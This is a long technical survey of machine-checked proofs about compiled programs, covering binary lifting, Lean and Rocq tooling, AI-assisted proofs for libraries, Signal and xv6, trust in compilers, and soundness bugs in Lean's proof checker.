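The tool first uses the processor model to derive a theorem about each instruction. It then works out which instructions can follow which, and separates inner loops from outer ones where it can. Finally, it joins the theorems with one rule for sequences and another for loops. Under the sequence rule, if some code leads from P to Q and also from Q to R, it leads from P to R. An earlier version spent most of its time joining theorems. The new version states all the theorems about the same set of instructions, so each join takes only a few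 fast operations. For a hash function with 1,352 instructions, the time fell from 5,366 seconds to 56. Deriving the theorems about individual instructions from the processor model took another 500 seconds, which was most of the remaining time.

The earlier version also failed on code that calls functions through pointers, because it couldn't determine which function such a call would reach. The new version treats the instruction pointer as part of the state. It describes what happens before the call and, if execution returns, what happens after it, but not the call itself. Myreen and colleagues give the example of a loop that calls every function in an array, which is how glibc runs constructors before `main`.

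By then, they had used the technique on garbage collectors, Lisp interpreters and 12,000 lines of ARM code from seL4. Colias Group (2025) shows that HOL4 is still used for seL4, in a chain of tools that checks the kernel's binary against its C code.

### Lifting the Xen hypervisor

Ten years later, Verbeek, Bockenek and colleagues automated the search for some of the invariants. Their method, described in *Formally Verified Lifting of C-Compiled x86-64 Binaries* (2022), starts from binaries without source code or function names. "Lifting" a binary means working out which instructions it executes and in what order. To determine where a `ret` leads, the tool must show that no earlier instruction has overwritten the return address, which requires identifying those instructions first.

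The tool explores the binary by symbolic execution and records a description of the program's state at each address. When a second path reaches the same address, the tool merges the two descriptions. For example, if one path arrives with a = 3 and another with a = 4, it keeps 3 ≤ a ≤ 4 and drops any facts it can't reconcile. It repeats this until the descriptions stop changing, and each description is then an invariant.

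In the `strlen` loop, merging could establish that the code never overwrites its return address, since the loop never writes to memory. It couldn't derive `rax ≤ L`, because L doesn't appear in the code.

The tool tries to prove three properties of every function:

- The function doesn't overwrite its own return address.
- Each jump to a computed address can reach only a fixed, known set of places.
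- The function restores the registers that the calling convention requires it to restore.

A short example by Verbeek and colleagues shows why such facts can't be assumed. The code reads a jump target from a table and stores it at the address in `edi`. It then stores the number 1 at the address in `esi` and jumps to the stored target. If the two registers hold the same address, the 1 overwrites the target and execution jumps to address 1, which is in the middle of the first instruction, `3d c3 00 00 00`. The byte there, `c3`, encodes `ret`. Attackers look for accidental instructions like this one. The tool has no information on whether the registers are equal, so it includes both possibilities.

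Verbeek and colleagues lifted 45 binaries and 2,115 library functions of Xen, a hypervisor that runs several operating systems on one machine. These contain 399,771 instructions, but no machine-checked proof covers all of them. The proof that the lifting algorithm is correct was on paper, so a bug in the program that implements it could still produce wrong results. To remove this risk, the group can export the result to Isabelle, where nearly every instruction becomes a small theorem that Isabelle proves automatically and independently of the others. They did this for some common tools, such as `gzip` and `tar`, but couldn't do it for all of Xen because Isabelle had no rules for many of the instructions Xen uses.

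They also didn't try to prove that Xen works correctly, for instance that it keeps one guest system out of another's memory. They left out multithreaded programs and assumed that functions outside the binary don't modify the caller's part of the stack. The tool attached a warning to each jump it couldn't resolve, most often a call through a function pointer that another function had passed in.

Proving Zellic's theorem requires similar facts about return addresses and indirect jumps. It also requires facts about data, such as the contents of the heap's records or the input buffer, which this kind of merging isn't designed to find.

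### Why proof assistants slow down

A simulator can execute millions of instructions a second because it overwrites old values. A proof has to justify every change, and its expressions can grow with each step. In 2026, Lean's developers wrote that this problem had so far kept such proofs from scaling in proof assistants. They said that Adam Chlipala's group first documented it in Rocq and that it was equally present in Lean.

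It affects projects like Kraken, the other x86 model in Lean, which began after a hackathon with Google in December 2025. Kraken is for single-threaded software that computes with the common registers and memory. Andres Erbsen of Google reduced the scaling problem to a small challenge in an artificial language:

```
read b
a := b
a := a + a;  a := a - b      # this line appears n times
```

The task is to prove that the program reads exactly one value, leaves memory unchanged and ends with that value in `a`. If the value is v, each repetition computes v + v − v = v. There is no loop, and so no invariant to find. The proof only has to apply the right rule to each command in turn, but for n = 1,000 there are 2,000 assignments.

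If the proof never simplifies the value of `a`, one repetition turns v into (v + v) − v, and the next substitutes that whole expression for `a` in two places. After ten repetitions, the expression contains 2,047 copies of v. Simplifying after every step avoids this growth. Another remedy is sharing, in which the computer stores a repeated subexpression once and refers to it wherever it occurs.

The description of the state grows too. Lean represents it as the starting state followed by every assignment so far: b set to v, a set to v, a set to v + v, and so on. If each of 2,000 steps goes through the whole list, the computer handles about 2 million entries, and doubling the number of steps quadruples the time. In a realistic processor model, each step also changes flags and the instruction pointer.

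With Lean's default framework for writing proof procedures, the time needed for Erbsen's challenge grew faster than the program's size. The developers responded with a new framework called SymM, which applies rules more efficiently, preserves sharing, and reuses information from one simulation step in the next. With SymM, the time grows in proportion to the program's size up to at least n = 1,000.

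Preliminary results with Velvet, a program verifier built in Lean, suggest that this helps beyond the artificial example. Velvet used to take about three times as long as Dafny, an established verifier that relies on an automatic solver. After moving to SymM, Velvet was faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks. Lean's developers think this kind of speed is necessary to verify software as large as the Signal messenger.

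Even a finished proof can be too large to check on an ordinary computer. The mathematician who writes Xena tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem and quickly ran out of memory. It compiled on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory, which Anthropic provided. Contracts also make large proofs easier to check, because a computer can check the proofs of separate functions in parallel and can use the contract for `strlen` to check a caller without repeating the loop's proof.

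### What language models contribute

Symbolic execution can carry out the steps, but it doesn't determine which invariant to use, which facts to prove separately or where to divide a function. A small number of specialists used to make these choices, and language models can now make many of them.

Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* (2025) describes how an AI agent typically works with Lean. The agent writes a proof, runs Lean, reads the errors, revises the proof and tries again. Lean is unusually strict, which makes it tiring for people but gives an agent detailed feedback. For `strlen`, an agent might first propose the invariant `rax < L`. Lean would reject the proof with `0 < L` still to be shown. That is false for the empty string, so the agent could replace `<` with `≤`.

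As with `omega`, a bad guess at an invariant wastes time but can't make the theorem wrong, unless the proof exploits a fault in the proof checker. The invariant doesn't appear in the final statement about the program. The same applies to lemmas, the smaller theorems used within a proof, and to most contracts. When a model proposes a false lemma, no valid proof of it exists, and the model has to give it up. Langley recalls working on a proof by hand for hours before finding that the goal was false. A model can do this many times without anyone else noticing.

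Models also repair proofs that have stopped working. This is particularly useful for binaries, because a new compiler version can change the registers, the order of instructions and most of the addresses even if the source code stays the same. The seL4 team had to structure its proofs carefully so that people could adapt them after each code change. Langley suggests that such careful structuring may matter less if a model can write the proof again, although the checker must still be able to process the proof without running out of memory. Models managed this in Langley's limited tests.

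Older automation makes this work easier. Lean's `grind` procedure, by Leonardo de Moura and Kim Morrison, collects known facts, merges equal expressions and passes the results between several specialized solvers. It is designed for steps that need both equality and arithmetic, like the one in `advance`. A model that can leave such steps to `grind` writes shorter proofs and has fewer chances to make mistakes.

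### What people still do

The experiment at Galois, which used 2025 models, also showed where this arrangement failed. A researcher directed Claude Code stage by stage as it formalized a 2009 paper about concurrent programs. About halfway through, the formalization had reached 2,535 lines of Lean, almost none of them written by hand. The researcher still thought the work had probably taken longer than it would have without AI. The main reason was a rare kind of mistake in which Claude misunderstood a concept, wrote the misunderstanding into its comments and later relied on those comments. Lean reported no error because the definitions were consistent, even though they didn't match the paper's meaning.

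More than 60% of that code was definitions, and Galois warns that being sure of them would require a careful audit. The checker rejects a wrong invariant but not a wrong definition. Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore have a person guide the agent that writes specifications, while the agents that write proofs work on their own.

Models have since become much better at long tasks. Lean's developers describe a project in which Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts. The borrow checker controls how programs may use references to data. The proof took 39,000 lines of Lean and 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. The models repaired proofs, applied successful patterns to similar cases and handled routine cases, but Sergey had to supply new proof strategies.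 The reasoning about function calls took two days.

Lean's developers also report that a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean on its own and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original. This property fits in a few lines, so a person can easily check it, but someone also has to decide whether it is enough. Even code that copied its input unchanged could satisfy it, because it doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller than the original.

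Few programs have such an obvious specification, and people may be tempted to let the model choose one. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Opus 5.5 formalize a software kit from a couple of short prompts, which led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs and race conditions (errors that depend on the timing of concurrent operations). They consider this very effective for finding bugs, but it doesn't establish that the code is correct.

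In the Zellic and V12 project, Leip expects people to examine the statements and the execution model. The statements are specific to each program but much shorter than the proofs.

### From person-years to weeks

People wrote the proofs for the seL4 kernel, and this took them about ten times as long as designing and implementing it, even though the project was large enough for them to become very experienced. Langley cites this figure from the team's own retrospective.

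seL4's 200,000 lines of proof took 20 person-years, or about 45 lines a day at 220 working days a year. Sergey's project produced more than 1,400 a day. Part of this difference is probably padding, because there is little pressure on a model to keep a proof short. Some AI-written proofs are very long, such as the 6.5 million lines that Chaudhuri and colleagues' agents produced. The estimate for the Move project is more useful because it compares two ways of doing the same work. It suggests that AI models from early 2026 made an expert four to five times faster.

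Zellic and V12's six weeks are calendar time, so comparing them with seL4's 20 person-years requires knowing how many people took part and how much computing the models used. The seL4 theorem is also stronger. Still, a specialist team in 2009 would probably not have attempted a proof about glibc's start-up code on a six-week schedule.

Later programs could take less work to prove. Leip counts the proof checker and the execution model as one-time work that many programs can share. Proofs about glibc's start-up could be shared too, if they don't depend on one binary's addresses. A second program would then need new proofs mainly for its own code and any library routines the first one didn't use. Anthropic has already worked this way across many programs, with proofs about the compiled code of 123 libraries.

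## Other proofs about compiled programs

Three other groups published large machine-checked proofs about compiled code in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic proved that test programs for 123 libraries never crash, Google DeepMind proved security properties of code from the Signal messenger, and two researchers at MIT verified a small operating system kernel. The projects deal with different processors and prove different things, so comparing them by proof length alone would be misleading. Together with some older work, they help in judging Leip's claim to be first.

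### Fuzz tests as theorems

Fuzzing is a kind of testing in which a computer runs a program on huge numbers of partly random inputs and waits for it to crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this continuously for open-source libraries. A library can't run by itself, so its developers write a harness, a short function that takes arbitrary bytes and passes them to the library. A made-up harness for a library that reads documents could look like this:

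```
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    doc *d = doc_parse(data, size);
    if (d != NULL) doc_free(d);
    return 0;
}
```

The function's name is fixed so that the fuzzer can find it. The harness has no correct outputs to compare against, and the test fails only if the program crashes.

Anthropic and the verification company Theorem turned 239 such harnesses into theorems. *Pre-QED* (2026), a paper about the limits of this method, calls the project OSS-Verify and describes how it works. The starting point is an executable for RISC-V that contains the harness and the library. Software combines this executable with Theorem's formal models of RISC-V and of a Linux process, and with the requirement that the program never crashes. The result is a specification that no person has written by hand. Simplified, it has this form:

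```
For every input d shorter than 64 MB:
    the run of the executable on d ends normally.
```

The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), ending normally means ending without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code).

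Kleppmann expects writing specifications to become the hard part of verification, but here the libraries' developers had in effect already written them as fuzz tests. Some harnesses check for more than crashes. If a harness asserts that compressing and then decompressing an input returns the original, the theorem covers that property too.

However, each theorem covers only what its harness does. *Pre-QED* points out that a fuzz harness shows only one way to use a library, so the proof can hold even if the library has bugs. Suppose the document library also has a function `doc_edit` that overflows a buffer. The harness above never calls it, so the theorem about the harness would still be true.

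The paper's remedy is a "verification harness", which models every legal way of using the library. Such a harness could use the input bytes to select the next function to call and its arguments. A proof for every input would then cover every permitted order of calls. That proof would also be much harder, because the invariants would have to describe every state that a sequence of calls can produce. The researchers released their harnesses as open challenges for others to prove.

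#### The size of the proofs

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total length in its headline. The proofs are in Rocq, and OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts them at about 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions. That is 33 lines per instruction, compared with 160 in Goel and colleagues' word-count proof. Proving exactly what a program computes, as the word-count proof does, takes more work per instruction than showing that it doesn't crash, and proofs about musl can be reused for many binaries. At 600,000 lines each, 239 proofs would total only 143 million lines, so either some of the proofs are considerably longer or the 180 million includes shared material.

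The reported figures for cJSON, a small library for the JSON data format, are 391 lines of C and about 630,000 lines of proof. The proof figure fits well with OpenNET's. The library's main source file alone has about 3,000 lines, so the 391 lines can't be the whole library and are presumably only the code that the test uses. The ratio of about 1,600 lines of proof per line of C is misleading because the proof also has to deal with the parts of musl in the binary, which are not among the 391 lines.

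#### Bugs and limits

OpenNET reports that Claude, while working on the proofs, found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Anthropic says some of the bugs had gone unnoticed for years.

The project also included two stronger results. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the public standard for the zlib format. It also wrote a Rust interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of CPython. The team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the interpreter and the real CPython. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases and differed in about 850, which OpenNET describes as known edge cases.

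The proofs don't cover multithreading, dynamic linking, hardware faults or the library files that most people use. Leip quotes Anthropic's own remark that these libraries mostly run on x86 or ARM and link dynamically to glibc. A bug in a library's C code will usually occur on every processor, so a proof for RISC-V is good evidence about the same C code on x86. It is weaker evidence about code that a library includes only on x86, such as handwritten vector routines. It doesn't cover glibc or mistakes that a compiler makes only when producing x86 code.

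### Proofs of secrecy for Signal

A messenger can send private messages unencrypted without ever crashing. The important properties for a messenger concern what an attacker can learn, and these were the subject of AlphaProof Code, which Google DeepMind announced on November 10. Chaudhuri and colleagues used it on `libsignal`, the reference implementation of Signal's protocol, compiled for AArch64, the 64-bit instruction set of the ARM processors in nearly all smartphones.

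The proofs cover two parts of the protocol. In the PQXDH handshake, two people's devices agree on a first secret key using methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The Triple Ratchet then keeps replacing the keys as the conversation continues. This is meant to give forward secrecy, so that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages, and post-compromise security, so that the thief loses access once the two devices have exchanged fresh secrets. The proofs also cover authentication, the property that a message comes from its apparent sender.

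Cryptographers had analysed Signal's protocol before, but a sound protocol doesn't help if the code departs from it. For example, if the protocol requires a device to delete an old key but the code keeps a copy, a thief can read old messages despite the protocol's forward secrecy. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their proofs as the first to connect guarantees about a protocol with the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

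They used two kinds of security proof. A symbolic proof treats encryption as perfect. The attacker can intercept, copy and combine messages, but can decrypt one only with the right key. A computational proof is more realistic. It treats messages as strings of bits, allows the attacker any efficient algorithm, and shows that the attacker's chance of success is tiny. It assumes, for instance, that nobody can efficiently break the underlying cipher. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the computational proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers. The handshake's protection against a future quantum computer has only a symbolic proof.

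The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof. The proofs rely on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, which people have to trust because Lean can't check that they mean what they should. This trusted part is only 0.4% as long as the proofs, but it would still take a long time to read. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, give the length as "over three million lines" of proof. Both figures can be correct, though they probably count different material.

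The work took four weeks. The proofs are about a small command-line program linked with `libsignal`, and they cover setting up one-to-one sessions and exchanging messages in them. They leave out the rest of the library, including key generation. If a device generated predictable keys, an attacker could guess them, and the protections that the team proved would be of no use. The proofs also don't cover the Signal app that people install, which is a different binary.

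EconoTimes also reports a test of the specifications. The team put two old bugs back into test binaries, and machine-checked proofs showed that each binary violated one of the symbolic security theorems. This shows that the specification is strong enough to exclude those bugs, which a failed attempt at a proof would not have shown.

### A kernel from power-on

Leip's model assumes, without proof, how the Linux kernel may respond to a system call. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) proves a theorem about a kernel itself. The kernel is xv6, a small Unix-like system for teaching, whose 6,657 lines of C and assembly compile to 8,725 RISC-V instructions. Kaashoek and Zeldovich published the paper in September and revised it on October 11. Zeldovich also worked on Anthropic's proofs.

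Their model includes almost everything that the models of user programs leave out. It covers eight processor cores, shared memory, a disk, serial ports, interrupts and power failures. The cores follow RISC-V's official formal model, which breaks each instruction into smaller steps, such as looking up an address in the page tables. Another core or a device can act between any two of these steps.

#### What the theorem allows

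The main theorem describes what someone at the console can see. If the user types `echo hello world`, the system can only print `hello world` or one of a few listed errors, such as a message that the program couldn't start because memory had run out. The theorem also covers files that survive a restart. If the user writes `again` to a file, switches the machine off and on, and searches the file for lines that contain an `a`, the system must print `again`.

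These guarantees no longer apply after some commands. After `echo xx > /sh`, which overwrites the shell program, the console may print anything, even after a restart. But the kernel's invariants still hold, so the user can't corrupt the kernel this way. Users can also run an unverified program in a sandbox. That program may print anything until the next restart, but it can modify only files that were already open when it started.

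This theorem therefore covers seven user programs as well as the kernel, from the moment the machine starts. In a sense, this run is more complete than Leip's, which begins with a system call to a running kernel whose behaviour the model only describes. But xv6 is a far simpler environment for a program. It has about two dozen system calls, compared with several hundred in Linux, and xv6 programs use their own small library, which has little in common with glibc.

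#### Eight cores at once

Most of the difficulty comes from concurrency. Suppose two cores run `count++`, which compiles to three instructions that load the number, add one, and store the result. If `count` is 5 and both cores load it before either stores, both store 6 and one increment is lost. A lock prevents this. Each core calls `acquire` before it accesses `count` and `release` afterwards, and `acquire` makes a core wait while another holds the lock.

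Proving this by going through the possible orders is hopeless. Eight cores with three instructions each can interleave in about 3.7 × 10^17 ways. Kaashoek and Zeldovich use concurrent separation logic, in which a proof must own a piece of memory before its code may use it. The statement

`count ↦ v`

means that the memory at `count` contains v and that nobody else may touch it. While the lock is free, the lock owns this statement. A core that acquires the lock receives it, and must hand it back, possibly with a different v, when it releases the lock. The logic never lets two cores own the same location for writing at the same time. The proof about `count++` can therefore go through its three instructions as if the core were alone. A general theorem about the logic then carries the result over to the model in which all the cores and devices run at once.

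Contracts like the one for `strlen` also need a different form here, because a kernel never finishes and an interrupt can take a core away from a function at any instruction. Kaashoek and Zeldovich therefore express every result in terms of whether a core can safely keep running forever. Roughly, the contract for `acquire` states that if it is safe to continue at the caller's next instruction while holding the lock, it is safe to start `acquire` now. The proof about the caller has to establish that continuing is safe. Leip's model doesn't need this form because it has only one thread and the theorem assumes that nothing interrupts it from outside.

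#### Effort, bugs and limits

The project took 102 days, including building the framework, and produced 1.6 million lines of Rocq proofs. That is 183 lines per kernel instruction, which is somewhat too high because the total also includes proofs about the user programs. AI agents wrote much of the proof text, but the two researchers worked out the overall plan and much of the structure between the top-level theorem and the code. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper.

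They found 11 bugs in xv6, including some that could crash the kernel, even though many people have read xv6 closely because universities use it to teach how kernels work. They also found a bug in the official RISC-V model and another in the tool that translates the model into Lean.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich acknowledge several limits to their proof. The theorem is a safety property, so a system that printed nothing would satisfy it. They ruled that out by starting xv6 in an emulator and typing the command. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that one process can't learn another's secrets. Their model of shared memory lets cores delay writes and reorder reads, but the RISC-V standard permits further kinds of reordering, so the proof may not apply to every RISC-V processor.

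### Harder platform, less code

The four projects of 2026 compare as follows:

| | Zellic and V12 | Anthropic and Theorem | AlphaProof Code | xv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | 64-bit x86 | RISC-V | AArch64 | RISC-V with eight cores |
| C library | glibc | musl | unclear | xv6's own small library, for the user programs |
| Extent of the run | from `execve` to `exit_group` | a test program's run on one input | session set-up and messages, without key generation | from power-on, including restarts |
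| Property | every run that reaches `main` ends in a specified way | no crash, memory error or failed assertion, for inputs under 64 MB | secrecy and authentication | only permitted console output, and an intact kernel |
| Proof assistant | Lean | Rocq | Lean | Rocq, later also Lean |
| Programs | one, for the complete run | 239 | one | a kernel and seven user programs |

Zellic and V12 chose a harder platform than Anthropic did, in both the processor and the C library. Their platform is also the one most Linux servers and desktop computers use.

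But Anthropic's work covers more code. If 18,000 instructions is typical of its binaries, all 239 together contain about 4 million, although many of these are the same musl routines in different files. Zellic and V12 have one theorem about a complete run and some statements about other binaries. So far only Anthropic has shown that its framework works on hundreds of programs, though Zellic and V12's might work just as well.

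The two approaches could be combined by compiling Anthropic's harnesses, which are ordinary source code, for x86 and linking them statically to glibc. Zellic's model would cover the resulting program if it were single-threaded and loaded at a fixed address. Someone would have to redo the proofs about each library's machine code because the instructions would be different, though an AI model could reuse many of the ideas for invariants.

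### Earlier proofs about complete programs

Proofs that reach down to machine code are much older than these projects. In 1989, William Bevier, Warren Hunt, J Moore and William Young described a "stack" in which a compiler, an assembler and a processor design each had a machine-checked proof, and the proofs fitted together. Hunt later worked on the word-count proof with Goel. zkSecurity is using AI agents to write RISC-V assembly and prove it correct in Lean. It calls verifying assembly code "an old topic" and traces its approach to a 2013 paper about writing assembly inside Rocq.

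#### CakeML

The closest earlier work on x86 is probably CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. Ramana Kumar, Magnus Myreen, Michael Norrish and Scott Owens introduced it in 2014. They worked in HOL4, like Myreen's earlier work on decompilation. CakeML avoids long proofs about machine code by combining two theorems:

```
Program:    the source program always behaves acceptably.
Compiler:   the machine code behaves like the source program,
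            except that it may stop early if memory runs out.
Together:   the machine code behaves acceptably
            up to the point where it ends or runs out of memory.
```

People prove the first theorem for each program, but the second only once, for the compiler. They can then reason about a language with lists and functions and still get a theorem about machine code. Researchers have verified CakeML versions of tools such as `cat`, `grep` and `sort` this way. The compiler can produce code for 64-bit x86. The exception for running out of memory loosely resembles Leip's exception for start-up.

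On Linux, though, a CakeML program relies on an ordinary C file to set up its memory, start it and carry out its input and output. This file links to the system's C library, glibc. The theorem assumes that the C file and the library work correctly, and it begins where the CakeML code takes over, after glibc has run its start-up code. The method also applies only to programs written in CakeML, so it can't verify existing C programs or glibc.

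In 2019, Andreas Lööw and colleagues closed this gap on a different machine. They designed a simple processor called Silver, proved that its hardware design was correct, and supplied verified machine code for the system calls. CakeML programs could then run on it without unverified C. Their theorem covers more of the system than Leip's does, but Silver is a research processor and doesn't run Linux.

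#### bedrock2

In 2021, Andres Erbsen, Samuel Gruetter, Adam Chlipala and colleagues also published a proof that includes the hardware. Their device switches a light on and off in response to network packets. They wrote its software in bedrock2, a small language similar to C, and proved the program, the compiler and a RISC-V processor correct in Rocq. The final theorem describes only the signals between the processor and the devices attached to it. It covers every sequence of packets, including malformed ones an attacker might send.

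This device runs from power-on until someone switches it off. It has no operating system, C library or other programs, so the theorem needs no description of how a kernel behaves, and its trusted base is much smaller than that for a Linux program. But the team could achieve this only by writing the software with a proof in mind and choosing a simple processor, whereas Zellic and V12 had to work with the existing glibc.

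### Which part is new

Leip's claim depends on most of its qualifiers. If it were only about complete runs of Linux programs, Anthropic's proofs for RISC-V and musl would have come first, by eight days. If it covered complete runs on any system, the devices of 2019 and 2021 would have come first, by years. If it didn't require the proof to cover start-up code, Goel and colleagues' 2014 theorem about an x86 program with Linux system calls would have come first, followed by CakeML's programs for x86. The lifting of Xen covered far more x86 code than any of these, but only part of that work had a machine-checked proof, and it didn't establish what the code computes. AlphaProof Code appeared eleven days after Zellic's announcement, so it doesn't affect who was first.

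None of the earlier projects has a published, machine-checked proof that covers the whole run of a 64-bit x86 Linux program containing glibc, so the claim looks right.

Of these features, the use of glibc is what makes the proof difficult. None of the earlier proofs had to deal with glibc's start-up, on x86 or any other processor. Without a library, a program of three instructions can make the `exit` system call directly, and proving a theorem about its complete run on x86 Linux would be an exercise for students.

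## What still has to be trusted

### The compiler and the source language

A theorem about a binary holds even if the compiler that produced the binary has bugs. A theorem about C code is only useful if the compiler preserves the code's meaning, and Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, thinks it's a bad idea to rely on that. Keles points to a 2011 study in which Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr of the University of Utah fed randomly generated programs to C compilers. Over three years, they reported more than 325 bugs that the compilers' developers hadn't known about. Every compiler they tested sometimes turned a valid program into wrong code without any warning. This was one of their examples:

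```
int foo(void) {
    signed char x = 1;
    unsigned char y = 255;
    return x > y;
}
```

C converts both numbers to ordinary integers before comparing them, and 1 isn't greater than 255, so the function should return 0. With the version of GCC in Ubuntu 8.04.1, it returned 1. The compiler may have treated 255 as a signed byte, in which the same bits mean −1. Someone could have proved from the source code that the function returns 0 without discovering the bug, but an attempt to prove this about the binary would have failed and revealed it.

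Working on the binary also avoids having to decide what the source code means. If `x` is a signed integer with the highest possible value, `x + 1` wraps round on the processor, so `x + 1 > x` is false. But C leaves signed overflow undefined, so a compiler may assume it never happens and replace the comparison with "true". A proof about the source has to rule out the overflow or allow for anything the compiler might do. The binary already contains the instructions the compiler produced, so a proof about it only has to cover those.

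Proofs about source code also tend to leave out the runtime, the supporting code that a language adds to every program. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes fuzzing lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib written in Lean with machine-checked proofs. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime. A 156-byte ZIP file can give the size of its contents as 2^64 − 1 bytes. When the runtime adds space for its own records, the total wraps round to 23 bytes, and the runtime then reads the data into a buffer of that size. The proofs were about the Lean code, so they didn't cover this. A statically linked binary contains the runtime, so a proof that its complete run never overflows a buffer would have failed at this bug.

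#### Verified compilers

People can also remove the compiler from the trusted base by proving it correct. Xavier Leroy and colleagues did this for CompCert, a C compiler whose proof is in Rocq. Tolmach and Klaus describe the method as proving that each language construct translates correctly, then extending this to whole programs by induction on their structure.

Yang and colleagues tested CompCert too. After about six years of processor time, they had found no case where the development version of early 2011 produced wrong code, though they had found such cases in every other compiler they tested. They had also found errors in earlier versions of CompCert, in parts that the proof didn't cover. CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor didn't limit the size of a number that the real instruction holds in 16 bits, so CompCert could output an instruction that doesn't exist. The assembler rejected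 it, which prevented any harm.

CompCert wouldn't have helped Zellic and V12 much, because it can't compile glibc, which depends on GCC's extensions to C, and glibc's fastest routines are written in assembly. The seL4 team kept GCC and used automatic tools to compare the compiled kernel with its C code. *A Deep Dive into seL4's Binary Verification Story* (Spinale, 2025) lists this work as completed in 2013. Bugs in GCC then matter only if they affected the compiled kernel, but the comparison still needs a formal model of C.

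### Whether a machine model is simpler

Leip says another reason to work on binaries is that the model is simpler than a model of the source language. This is surprising for x86, since Intel's manual has about 5,000 pages and describes more than 4,000 instructions, while the 2011 C standard has about 700 pages.

The claim that the machine model is smaller than a source-level one makes more sense with Leip's qualification, "at full coverage". A source-level proof about a complete run of a glibc program would need a model of C, including GCC's extensions. It would also need rules for x86 instructions, even AVX-512, because routines like the EVEX version of `strcmp` exist only in assembly. The proof would therefore need much of the machine model in addition to the C model. If the program also contained Rust or C++, it would need models of those languages too.

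Some languages have no precise written definition to start from. Andrews and Zhang point out that Python has only a reference manual, so in practice the language is whatever CPython does. Their 613,318 lines of Lean cover 16% of CPython. Many of those lines are proofs, but a complete model of Python would still be very large. Someone with a model of x86 could do without a model of Python, but would have to reason about the interpreter's machine code.

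A proof about a self-contained C function needs only a small part of C, so its model of C can be smaller than a model of x86. Mistakes would still be easier to find in the x86 model, because anyone can test it by running an instruction on a processor and comparing the results. A model of C can't be tested this way, because two correct compilers can produce programs that behave differently wherever the standard leaves a choice.

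### The proof checker

In July 2026, Lean's proof checker accepted an invalid proof, an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture published by Ramana Kumar. The conjecture is that you always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick behind the disproof to a short proof of `False`, a statement from which every other statement follows. A bug that lets a checker accept a proof of `False` is called a soundness bug.

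The fault was in how the checker handled certain type definitions. Lean users can define a tree as a node with a list of smaller trees:

```
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

Because `Tree` appears inside `List`, the proof checker makes a special copy of `List` for trees. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the bug affected types with a parameter that none of their values use. The copy omitted that parameter, so the checker never examined it. An attacker could put something nonsensical there and get a proof of `False` accepted. Ordinary Lean text couldn't do this, because Lean checks the parameter before the definition reaches the proof checker, so the attack needed a program that passed the definition to the checker directly. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

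#### Independent checkers

Lean can export a proof so that other programs can check it. The main checker at the time, nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, had also accepted the Collatz proof. Kumar's proof exploited both the bug in Lean and an unrelated one in nanoda, which nanoda's developers had fixed a week before.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) took this as a sign that independent checkers aren't worth the effort. (Lean's developers call the proof checker the kernel.) Paulson, who created Isabelle, knew of no case in which such a checker had caught an error that the main one missed. Two days later, de Moura reported several. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to search Lean's proof checker for more mistakes, and nanoda caught every one the AI found. These cases came from a deliberate search, so Paulson may still be right that no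 independent checker had ever stopped a bad proof in normal use. But they show that a second checker helps if people keep it up to date.

Paulson also criticizes Lean's checker for doing too much. Isabelle builds definitions of types like `Tree` outside the checker, from a few basic axioms, so a mistake in that work can't produce a contradiction. This is laborious for the proof assistant's developers, but it leaves less to trust.

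#### A verified checker

The obvious remedy is to prove the checker correct as well. Joachim Breitner of Lean's development organization supervised Claude as it wrote and verified con-leche, a proof checker for Lean written in Lean. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), its main theorem is that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A false statement such as 2 + 2 = 5 can't have such a model, so con-leche can never accept a proof of it. Con-leche is also fast, checking all of Lean's main mathematics library in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

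The theorem assumes that set theory is consistent. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. There is also a circularity, because Lean's official checker checked the proof about con-leche. A bug in the official checker could in principle have let a faulty proof through, but only if this proof triggered it.

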